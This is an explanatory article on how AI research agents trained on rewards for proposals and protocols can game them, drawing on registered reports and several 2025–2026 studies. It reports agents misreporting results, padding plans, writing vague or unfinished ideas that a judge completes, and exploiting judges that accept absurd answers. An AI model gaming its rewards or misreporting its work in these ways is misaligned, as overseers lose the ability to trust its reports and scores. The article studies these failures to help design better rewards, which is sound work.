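# How research agents could game rewards for proposals and protocols

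## What it means to reward a research plan before any results exist

A research agent is an AI system that proposes studies and may also run them and report on them. Most current ones are language models that use a computer to search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft the paper. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a separate proposal stage, in which it decides what to measure, writes that down, and develops several ways of measuring it before building anything. Such agents can already have good ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods that agents proposed for reducing problems such as deception in language models beat the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

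Training a research agent requires a signal of what counts as good research. The obvious signal is the result of the study. A plan-only reward instead depends only on the proposal or protocol. The trainer sets it before results exist and doesn't change it in response to them. Scientific journals have used a version of this scheme with human researchers since 2013, so there is some experience of which problems it does and doesn't fix.

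### Why results make a risky reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A high score has the same effect on training whether or not the model earned it in the way the developers hoped. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well in a way its developers would reject if they understood it.

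An agent rewarded for striking positive findings can earn the reward by testing a correct hypothesis properly, which is hard. It can also invent the numbers, or run twenty analyses and report the one that worked. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of "algorithmic p-hacking", which means searching through possible analyses until one gives a publishable answer, and of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the model under test. Results can also be selected misleadingly when no single step looks dishonest. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) points out that the part of an AI research system that selects which results go forward may have access to test scores repeatedly, and if it favours high ones, it will systematically promote results that don't hold up.

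Agents already seem to do quite a lot of this. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents fifteen open problems from working scientists and asked for a follow-up paper on each. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of earlier agent runs on two engineering tasks. Of the experiments that the agents had read as improvements, only 16% on one task and 29% on the other had beaten the best result of the run so far.

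These figures need some care. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues traced individual numbers in the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. That looks more like confusion than invention, though the numbers in the papers are still wrong. On a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge also passed twice as many as the original judge, so the figure of 114 depends a good deal on the judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a close reading of two agents' code and logs found no misrepresentation, although seven of the eleven people who made a prediction had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Both agents had started with marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results.

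None of these studies compared an agent trained on results with one trained on something else, so they don't show how much a reward for results adds to the problem. The argument rests on how training works. If agents already misreport results without a special reward, then a reward that misreporting helps them earn will make it more frequent. Taking the reward away removes only that incentive, so an agent that misreads its own logs will go on misreading them.

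### How journals came to judge the plan

Human researchers face the same pressure. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a paradox in which scientists learn that they must not influence their results, but also that their careers depend on clear, novel, positive ones. Some respond by reporting only the analyses that tell a good story, and others by rewriting the hypothesis to match what they found, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

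Reviewers make this worse. The blog post *Conclusion-Blind Review* describes an experiment, published by Michael Mahoney in 1977, in which 75 journal reviewers received manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views.

The remedy is results-blind review, in which reviewers judge a study by its question and method without seeing its results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed it in 1966, and a parapsychology journal was practising a form of it by 1976. The version that caught on is the registered report, which journals review in two stages. At Stage 1, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before doing the study. If reviewers are satisfied, often after revisions, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the finished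 paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The authors then do the study and submit the results at Stage 2. Reviewers check whether the authors kept to the protocol and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they may not reopen questions about the method. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page, more than 300 journals use the format.

Researchers earn nearly all of the reward for a registered report at Stage 1. At the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports, the rejection rate at Stage 2 was zero when he and Tzavella wrote. The format is therefore a fair test of what happens when people are rewarded for a plan. In one comparison within psychology that Chambers and Tzavella cite, 56% of registered reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary articles. Some of that gap may arise because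 authors bring riskier hypotheses to a format that guarantees publication, or because the format attracts authors who were already careful. Either effect would have to be large to account for a difference of that size.

The phrase "results-blind review" also has a narrower use, in which the authors already have results but the journal hides them from reviewers. The authors may still have massaged the data or shaped the method section around what they found. A registered report protects against this because reviewers assess the plan before any results exist.

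### From in-principle acceptance to a training signal

A plan-only reward applies Stage 1 to reinforcement learning. The agent writes a plan, and a judge, which can be a model or a person, gives it a plan score that serves as the reward. Because "how good is this plan?" is a vague question, the judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. One criterion might require a control group, and another might require a stated rule for excluding data. A plan that meets seven of ten criteria gets a plan score of 0.7.

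There are two reasons to reward a plan before any results exist. The first, which also persuaded journals to do the same, is that an agent gains nothing by faking results if results earn no reward. The second is that reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts, and running experiments to score them is slow and expensive. In medicine, having a judge read the plan also avoids putting patients at risk. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model on plan scores in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, add that nobody can build a faithful simulator of a real medical trial, and that learning by trial and error in the real world raises ethical problems, especially early in training, when many plans will be bad.

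AI safety research has a similar idea. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each step an agent takes by an overseer's estimate of how useful it will prove, never by what happens next. They acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to win over the overseer.

That incentive is also the weak point of a plan-only reward. *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, by Binney, Smith and colleagues, points out that even with human authors, a registered report is only as good as the reviewing behind it. A training run puts much more pressure on its judge than any author puts on a reviewer, because it submits thousands of plans to the same judge and reinforces the ones that score well.

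### The gap between the score and the value

The judge gives the plan a score, *S*(plan), but the people paying for the research care about *V*(plan, execution), the worth of the study once somebody has carried it out. *V* doesn't depend on whether the finding is positive, so a well-run study that finds no effect can have a high *V*. Because *V* depends partly on execution, which hasn't happened yet, the judge can only guess at it from the text of the plan.

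Gaming is then any change to the plan that raises *S* without raising *V*. In symbols, it is a move from plan *p* to plan *p′* such that

*S*(*p′*) > *S*(*p*) while *V*(*p′*, *e*) ≤ *V*(*p*, *e*),

where *e* is the way the study would really go if someone ran it.

One example is statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. An experiment that compares two groups of 64 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, but only about a 20% chance if the true difference is 0.2. Suppose the rubric has an item for power of at least 80%, the minimum in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidance for authors, and earlier work points to the smaller effect. A plan with 64 people per group fails the item. The agent can fix this by raising the sample to nearly 400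 per group, which costs money and makes the study far more informative. Or it can keep the same sample and change the expected effect in the justification from 0.2 to 0.5. Both changes earn the point, but only the larger sample raises *V*.

The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent. Enlarging the sample purely because the judge favors large samples isn't gaming, but claiming the larger effect is, even if the agent has come to believe in it. This is convenient for someone building a reward, because checking a plan is usually easier than establishing what a model believes.

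The underlying problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In the Goodhart effect, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to game the measure. A plan's score can be treated as its true value plus some error by the judge, so the highest-scoring plan out of a thousand is chosen partly for the judge's mistakes and will tend to be worse than its score suggests. This is an ordinary selection effect, and one can correct for it. The problem is worse when training pushes the agent towards kinds of plan that nobody had in mind when they checked the judge. The judge's errors on those plans may be much larger, and a trial under light optimisation pressure may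 not reveal them.

In reinforcement learning, optimising a stand-in measure typically improves real performance at first, then makes it worse past some threshold, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the plan score still rises but real quality has stalled or fallen, so a rising score alone doesn't show that the plans are getting better.

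Valuable things that the judge does not score also tend to be neglected. A June 2026 blog post on AI reviewing, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, draws this lesson from the reforms that followed psychology's replication failures. Once signs of rigour become requirements, authors put their effort into showing those signs rather than into work that earns no credit, such as better theory.

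### Who runs the study, and what that earns

How much protection a plan-only reward gives depends on what happens after the judge has scored the plan.

In a *propose-only* arrangement, the agent never runs the study. For example, the model that Goel and colleagues trained drafts a plan, and human researchers refine it and decide whether to use it. The agent cannot falsify results because it never handles any. But if the plan is unworkable, the consequences fall on whoever tries to follow it, not on the agent.

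In a *run-unpaid* arrangement, the agent must carry out the plan that the judge accepted, and its reward does not depend on what it finds. This arrangement most closely resembles a registered report. Because the reward is already settled, training doesn't push the agent to work carefully, and a sloppy run with a tidy write-up earns as much as a good one. Journals address this problem at Stage 2. For instance, TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* have authors upload their raw data and laboratory log with the finished manuscript. A run-unpaid arrangement needs a similar check outside the reward.

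In a *double-pay* arrangement, the agent earns one reward for the plan and another for the results. The agent is again tempted to massage the results, and now also to write a plan that makes the second reward easy to get. Farquhar and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem. Their agent first wrote the tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. A research agent could similarly propose a hypothesis that is nearly certain to turn out true. A designer could make the second reward depend on keeping to the protocol and reporting everything, whatever the results. That should remove much of the temptation, provided someone can tell whether the agent kept to the protocol.

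Funders and journals already reward human researchers for plans, and researchers respond in four ways that matter for research agents. They overstate statistical power, for instance by assuming a larger effect than the evidence supports. They choose safe questions, partly because reviewers have to believe that even a null result would be interesting. An article at Good Authority argues that this requirement counts against ideas far from current scholarship. They also write attractive designs that can't be carried out with the available time, money or participants. Finally, some propose studies they have already run, a practice known as PARKing (preregistering after results are known), so they know the results during a review that is supposed to happen before either they or the reviewers do.

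## How models are trained on plan scores and what happened

In December 2025 Goel and colleagues described training a language model on plan scores and having human experts rate the result. Several groups have since built variants. All of them trained open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, so these experiments show which shortcuts a fairly weak model finds, and a stronger one may find others.

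### From published papers to a reward

Training of this kind needs thousands of research goals, each with its own way of scoring a plan. Goel and colleagues drew both from published papers. A language model picked out up to three novel insights from each paper and turned each into a research goal. The goal describes the problem the researchers faced and their constraints, but leaves out their solution. For each goal, the same model wrote 15 rubric items and a reference solution summarising what the researchers did. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cut the 15 items to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers. The group built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

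One of the goals is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The method must be fully automated, scale to many tools and keep up as the tools change. Some of the ten rubric items repeat these requirements, while others cover things that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The model in training gets only the goal, but the judge also gets the rubric and the reference solution.

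The judge needs that help because it is no more capable than the planner. It is a frozen copy of the same model, Qwen-3-30B, as it stood before training. For each rubric item, the judge looks at the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines. That part of the plan should:

- handle everything the item asks for
- give specific details of how
- have no overlooked flaws
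- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- agree with the rest of the plan

An item counts as satisfied only if the judge lists no violations. Models of this size tend to grade too leniently, so the group prompted the judge to write down the plan's weaknesses before grading the items.

The reward is then

reward = (items satisfied ÷ items in the rubric) − (1 if the plan breaks the format, otherwise 0).

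A plan breaks the format if it runs past 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it starts and ends. The penalty is large enough that an 800-word plan scores 0 if it satisfies all ten items and −0.4 if it satisfies six. The cap covers only the plan, so the model can reason for longer before writing it.

The group added the cap because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to touch on a rubric item, and language-model judges tend to favor longer answers. The cap limits plans to 750 words, but a model can still pack more components into that length.

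The training algorithm has the model write eight plans for the same goal and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that scores every plan too high by the same amount does little harm. But if the judge overrates one kind of plan, such as those crammed with technical detail, the model learns to write more plans of that kind.

The goal-specific rubric items and the seven guidelines both contributed to the reward's effect. In tests on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, training on the full reward raised the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%, as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet. Training without the goal-specific items gave 20.9%, and training without the guidelines gave 19.8%. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions instead lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model picked up their style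 and began to miss requirements that the goal stated outright.

### What the experts preferred

In the human study, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained 30-billion-parameter models on 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 allotted hours.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
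|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely outcomes if someone followed the plan to the letter | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, meaning few unnecessary steps and little needless complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed on which plan was better, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. A later version of Goel and colleagues' paper adds a comparison with a much larger model, Grok-4-Thinking, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals. Training on plan scores did produce plans that experts found better, so gaming doesn't explain the whole gain.

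The bottom two rows deserve more weight than the paper gives them. Goel and colleagues call the trained model's plans "slightly less clear to execute and more complex". "Slightly" is fair for clarity, where the result is close to an even split. On feasibility, though, the experts favored the comparison plans almost as strongly as they favored the trained model's plans overall. They were judging needless complexity, not whether a given lab had the money or equipment, so the result doesn't mean that the trained model's plans were impossible.

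Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study's closest measure of a plan's real value is the experts' forecast of its outcome. The forecast question assumed that someone would follow the plan exactly, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of following an unclear or overcomplicated plan. The overall rating does, because its question was about an average graduate student, and the trained model still did better on that rating.

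The trained model's plan for the tool-documentation goal is an example of the added complexity. It gave every tool its own software agent, backed by a message queue, a time-series database, a knowledge graph and live A/B tests. GPT-5-Thinking, one of the stronger models the group used for evaluation, marked five rubric items as satisfied, compared with two for the untrained model's plan. Gemini-2.5-Pro, another evaluator, also gave the trained model's plan five but wrote that the design was far too heavy for a research project.

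The group attributes this to the training judge being bad at assessing cost and effort. The structure of the rubric may also have contributed. The judge rates how efficiently the plan handles each of ten items, but never rates the efficiency of the plan as a whole, so ten mechanisms that each look reasonable can add up to an unreasonable project. One of the group's comparisons fits this reading. Judge models compared the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the full reward with one trained on the general guidelines alone. They preferred the fully trained model on every criterion except feasibility, where it won only 16.2% of the time.

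### When the two judges parted

During training, the group also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade plans as a held-out judge. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude-4-Sonnet's no longer rose with them, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation.

The training judge's scores for specificity rose throughout training, but Claude-4-Sonnet's stopped rising after about step 140. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the group suspects inflated the training judge's scores. On the guideline about cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell.

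The group chose the model from step 100 for its main results, so the experts rated plans from before the overall scores diverged. Their 70.0% figure applies only to that model, because no experts rated the later plans. But the experts were already marking the step-100 plans down on feasibility, so one aspect of quality had gone wrong before the overall scores diverged. A developer who watched only the overall scores would have missed this problem.

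The reliability of the 120-step figure depends on the held-out judge, and Claude-4-Sonnet was a weak choice. Its choice of the better plan matched the expert majority's 50.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.08. GPT-5-Thinking did much better, with 75.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. Claude-4-Sonnet had also helped select the rubric items, so it wasn't wholly independent of the reward.

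Two points favor Claude-4-Sonnet as a judge. The agreement figures come from comparing whole plans, while the training curves come from grading plans item by item. On feasibility, Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts 73.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20, close to GPT-5-Thinking's 0.23. The experts and a reasonably matched judge therefore both support the finding that plans became less efficient. The step at which overall quality stopped improving is much less certain, and a better judge might have put it earlier or later.

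The choice of judge matters even more in medicine and the other sciences, where the group ran no human study that could show which judge was right. Rubric scores from a jury of three frontier models rose by 12–22% in relative terms. When the same three models compared whole medical plans, GPT-5-Thinking chose the trained model's plan 60.7% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 69.1%, but Claude-4-Sonnet only 28.5%.

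### Criteria that the question gives away

Even a perfect judge is limited by its rubric. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that many rubric criteria give the judge little information because the question already contains the answer. They gave a language model each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The share of such criteria, which they call the leakage rate, ranged from 11.90% to 34.10% across five earlier datasets. The two highest rates, 31.29% and 34.10%, were for the machine-learning and preprint sets of Goel and colleagues.

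In the tool-documentation example, the goal and the first rubric item both require the framework to be fully automated. This kind of overlap is hard to avoid when one model writes the goal and the rubric from the same content, and it means a plan can earn points by paraphrasing the goal.

Some of these items are defensible, because plans do violate stated constraints and a judge ought to check for that. In the scheme of Goel and colleagues, a bare restatement should also fail, because the guidelines require the plan to explain how it will meet the item. The leakage rate therefore measures the opportunity to score by paraphrasing the goal, and paraphrasing could earn far fewer points than the rate suggests. Anyone building such a reward can easily test this by submitting a reworded copy of the goal as the plan and checking its score.

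Wang and colleagues reduced the overlap by splitting each paper into its research goal, background, method and experimental design. They wrote the question using only the goal and background, and the reference answer using only the method and experimental design. A model then proposed criteria, some from the question alone and some from the question and answer together, and the pipeline kept the ten ranked most important when compared with the answer. Leakage fell to 3.7%. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote these criteria and measured the leakage, so a check by people or a different model would make the comparison more convincing. The criteria are also still based on what a published team did, so a model can still earn points for proposing known work.

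### Length as a shortcut

Even with less leakage, the model still gamed the rubric in another way. Wang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had access to the rubric, then used reinforcement learning on plan scores. For their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage raised the rubric score on the machine-learning test set from 6.75 to 8.37. But the trained model's win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.6% to 68.2% when three judge models compared whole plans on the same test set.

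| Criterion | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Expected impact | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to reward hacking. They say the model wrote longer plans to match more rubric items, and the added complexity made the plans worse in other respects. They also note that nearly two thirds of their criteria concern the novelty of the method, so the training signal for experimental design was weaker. The pattern looks like over-optimisation, although the comparison relies on judge models and a very small planner, and the trained model's plans still beat the untrained model's on every criterion.

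*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalised ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000, because length influenced its scoring model. Keeping ideas within this range reduces how much length can affect their scores.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) instead made length one item on a nine-item checklist, with limits for each part of the proposal. This worked badly, since the trained model met the length limits 18% of the time when revising its proposals after feedback, while the untrained model met them 33% of the time. If a proposal loses one point for breaking a length limit but gains two from the extra text, its score still rises. Goel and colleagues' penalty is as large as the highest possible score, so exceeding the limit can't raise a plan's score.

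The training algorithm can have a length bias of its own, and both *EvoIdeator* and *Debate as Reward* used a version designed to remove it. This correction doesn't change the judge's scores, so training will still favor longer plans if the judge scores them higher.

### Rewards with perverse incentives

The checklist in *EvoIdeator* was an attempt to put the important things first. It treats five items as primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, handling of risk, and a method that can test the claim. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. The published formula is

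reward = number of primary items met, if the proposal meets at least four of the five;
reward = number of all nine items met, otherwise.

Secondary items are meant to add to the reward while a proposal is weak and stop counting once it is good. Under the published formula, a proposal that meets three of the five primary items and all four secondary items gets a reward of 7. If the model improves it to meet a fourth primary item, the reward falls to 4, and a proposal that meets all nine items gets only 5. If the training code follows this formula, the proposal with the highest reward fails two of the five primary items, which the designers cared about most.

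The results don't show whether the model learned to do this. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as a held-out judge, the model's revised proposals met about 3.2 primary items on average, close to the number the formula rewards most. But larger models that were never trained on this reward scored about the same, so the formula may not have influenced the result.

Making feasibility a primary item brought only a modest gain. The held-out judge considered 9% of the untrained model's first drafts feasible, and 19% of the trained model's. After feedback, the figures were 25% and 31%, a difference well within the margin of error for 96 test questions. Grounding and writing quality, by contrast, reached 99% after feedback. Good writing may be easier to learn from a score than a realistic sense of what data and equipment a study needs.

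Fan and colleagues reward improvement from one draft to the next. Their model writes an idea, receives comments from a second model, and revises. A third model scores each draft and its predecessor with the idea from a real paper for reference, and the reward is the sum of the increases. If a draft gets the same score each time the scorer reads it, the middle drafts cancel out:

[*S*(draft 1) − *S*(draft 0)] + [*S*(draft 2) − *S*(draft 1)] + … = *S*(last draft) − *S*(first draft).

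The model can therefore raise its reward by writing a better last draft or a worse first one. A developer using this scheme should plot the first drafts' scores over training, since a decline would suggest the model is learning to start badly.

The same group keeps the commenting model separate from the scoring model and argues that this blocks common forms of reward hacking, such as inserting high-scoring keywords or padding. The separation should prevent the model being trained from earning points merely by echoing the comments. But the scorer still reads everything that model writes, so the model can still appeal to it directly, and the group's own trouble with length shows that superficial features could affect the scores.

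### Perfect precision on 177 cases

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, put most of their effort into the judge. Their model receives a research question and proposes an idea. The judge compares the idea with the abstract of the paper the question came from, and gives a reward of 1 if the core method matches and 0 if it doesn't.

During training, the model exploited earlier versions of the judge in several ways. It wrote ideas that were far too long, full of details irrelevant to the question, or so vague that they could be read as almost anything. In the most striking exploit, the model left the idea itself unfinished. The judge, which was given the real abstract, filled the gap with an idea of its own, found that this matched the abstract, and awarded the point.

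To fix this, the group tried more than 50 ways of prompting and arranging the judge. They tested each on 177 ideas from earlier training runs, including some of the exploits. Seven experts had labelled the ideas as matching or not matching the published work. The first judge, a single call to one model, had a precision of 0.85, meaning that the experts had also accepted 85% of the ideas it accepted. In the final version, two "analyst" models debate the match and a third model decides. Its precision was 1.00 in all five test runs.

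That is a real improvement on those cases, but it is weaker evidence about training than it seems. The final judge reached a precision of 1.00 partly by accepting very little. Its recall, the share of genuine matches that it accepted, fell from 0.49 to 0.30. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the experts labelled about 56 of the 177 ideas as matches and that the judge accepted about 17 of those. With 17 correct acceptances out of 17, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the first judge's error rate was 15%. Running the test five times doesn't help much, because the cases are the same each time. A version with three analysts had a precision of 0.962, or roughly one mistaken acceptance.

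The group also chose the final judge by its performance on the same 177 cases. After more than 50 attempts, the winner's score will partly reflect luck and tuning to those cases. Testing the judge on a new set of labelled ideas would show how much.

The larger difficulty is that the policy changes during training. The 177 ideas came from models that had learned to exploit earlier judges. Once a new judge is in the training loop, training can push the policy towards that judge's own mistakes, and a fixed set can't contain exploits that no model has found yet. The policy also gets many more tries, because one pass through the group's 2,476 training questions, with eight ideas each, produces almost 20,000 ideas. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of bad ideas, which is consistent with its test results, it could give close to 200 false rewards per pass. Each could have a large effect, because when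 one idea in a group of eight gets a 1 and the rest get 0, the algorithm pushes the model strongly towards that idea, whether or not it deserved the point.

A precision of 1.00 on a fixed set therefore shows that the judge resists the exploits its designers already knew about. To learn whether the judge is still reliable at step 500, someone has to label a sample of the ideas it accepts at that step. Measures of drift, such as the exploitation rate, serve a similar purpose.

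Salimi and colleagues accept the low recall because they consider rewarding a bad idea more damaging than missing a good one. That is sensible, since missing a good idea mostly slows learning, while rewarding a bad one teaches the model the wrong thing. Low recall could still skew the model if the 30% of matches that the judge accepts share a superficial feature, such as wording close to the abstract's.

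The trained model held up fairly well with human experts. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, its ideas scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. Part of that gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Its ideas scored lower for feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29 for the untrained model. The judge models also mostly rated the trained model's ideas as less feasible, even without the selection step. This is unsurprising because the training judge is instructed to ignore datasets, evaluation metrics and experimental set-up, so nothing in the reward encourages a workable experiment.

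None of the five rewards includes anything learned from carrying out a plan. They differ in what else they leave out.

| Reward | What the judge has to go on | What the score can't reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | The goal, a plan of up to 750 words, ten rubric items, seven guidelines and a reference solution | The complexity of the plan as a whole, because the judge checks efficiency one item at a time |
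| Wang and colleagues | The question, the plan, ten criteria with little leakage, the same seven guidelines and a reference answer | Whether material added to match more criteria improves the study |
| *EvoIdeator* | The proposal and nine checklist items that are the same for every topic | Whether the data, equipment and access that the proposal calls realistic are really available |
| Fan and colleagues | Two successive drafts and the idea from a real paper | Whether the model could have written a better first draft |
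| Salimi and colleagues | The question, the idea and the abstract of a real paper | The experimental design, and the merit of a good idea that differs from the published one |

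## Predicting which human habits an agent will learn

A model can raise a plan's score under each of these rewards in several ways without improving the study. It is unlikely to find all of them during training, and a developer who can build only a few checks needs to know which flaws will probably appear first. Researchers have written plans for reviewers for decades, so their habits are a sensible starting point for a list of flaws to check for. To rank the list, the developer also has to measure the model and the judge.

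### What grant applicants admit to

In *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members of the main research funder in Flanders, Belgium. In autumn 2022 they asked how often respondents had engaged in various questionable research practices over the past decade. They define these as conduct that breaks accepted scientific codes, including minor breaches that many researchers think normal. Answers ranged from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always), and they counted 4 or more as regular.

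Of the 704 people who gave complete responses, 496 answered all the questions for both applicants and reviewers. Among those 496, 67% regularly engaged in at least one practice, and 42% engaged at least occasionally in at least half of the practices. The share who had engaged in none is 12% in the paper's abstract but 2.4% (12 people) in the results section. The abstract's figure looks like a mistake, since 12 out of 496 is 2.4%.

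The most common practice was overstating confidence in a proposal's predictions, which 28% did regularly and 75% at least sometimes. The question covered predictions in general, so the answers don't show how often applicants inflate expected effect sizes in particular. Improper use of funds at the end of a project was also common, and 21% admitted to doing it regularly. This habit has no counterpart in a plan-only reward because it happens long after the judge has scored the plan.

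These are percentages of respondents. Someone who overstated a prediction once in ten years is part of the 75%, so a developer can't read the figure as the share of plans that will contain the flaw. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly in Europe, and Conix and colleagues think some may have understated what they did.

Conix and colleagues expected people who reported more of these practices to report more success in winning grants, but they found no such association. This is weak evidence that gaming doesn't help applicants, because the measures combined applicants' practices with reviewers' practices, such as putting too little effort into a review, which wouldn't help anyone win a grant. It is still unclear from this result whether overstating confidence helps applicants win grants.

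### When the form creates the flaw

Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, argue that grant competition forces researchers into some questionable practices and gives them incentives for others. Most application forms ask for a timeline, milestones and expected results. Nobody can predict the course of research reliably, so even a scrupulous applicant has to make claims that the evidence can't support. Other practices are optional but improve the odds of funding, such as writing the proposal as an advertisement, sending the same project to several funders without telling them, or presenting work already under way as a plan. The three concede that most of these practices have rarely been studied, and they rely partly on readers recognising them.

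Active researchers describe the problem differently. For *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024), Meirmans held group sessions with 57 researchers in the Netherlands, where 20–30% of grant applications succeed, and Switzerland, where 50–60% do. Of the 317 written comments she analysed, 262 were about how funding shapes the science people do. Participants complained of predictable, fashionable, short-sighted and overpromising projects, and few connected funding with the questionable practices that surveys usually cover. The comment counts show what researchers worry about, which may differ from what they do. Still, a list of flaws that contains only broken rules would omit most of these researchers' complaints.

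Rubrics, like forms, seem able to force bad claims, although this is inference. If a rubric item demands an exact expected effect size for a question that no earlier study has addressed, every plan must give an unsupported number or lose the point. Rewriting the item, for instance to accept a range with reasons, would fix this. Deleting it may not be enough. In the 2021 paper, Conix and colleagues expect applicants to keep listing milestones even if funders stop asking for them, because applicants believe that milestones help. A model will likewise keep supplying confident numbers if the judge gives higher scores to plans that have them.

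### How often a flaw appears and how often it passes

A model can't learn a trick that it never produces, and it gains nothing from one that the judge always rejects. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) combine these two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the starting model's responses that show the flaw. The false-positive rate is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is the product of the two, and multiplying it by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of flawed responses rewarded per step when training begins.

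The group tested the idea on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. A separate rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, recorded whether the answer was right. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The experiments covered 14 such patterns.

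The 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 responses). The group therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the absurd ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the group rotated these rates across three versions of the model. This changed how often the model produced a pattern without changing how readily a given judge accepted it.

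The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of them, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and the highest propensity in 2. In six further runs, the group planted just two patterns, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had either higher propensity or a higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct every time.

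A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, and the judge it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the other in only one, because the more accurate judge happened to accept more of the planted patterns.

In two runs, the group repeated the training but automatically rejected the winning pattern. The model began exploiting a different pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. A developer who patches the judge against one flaw should therefore expect the model to exploit another soon after.

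The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The likely reason is the way the training algorithm compares responses to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share *q* of them, the push towards each accepted response is proportional to

√((1 − *q*) ÷ *q*).

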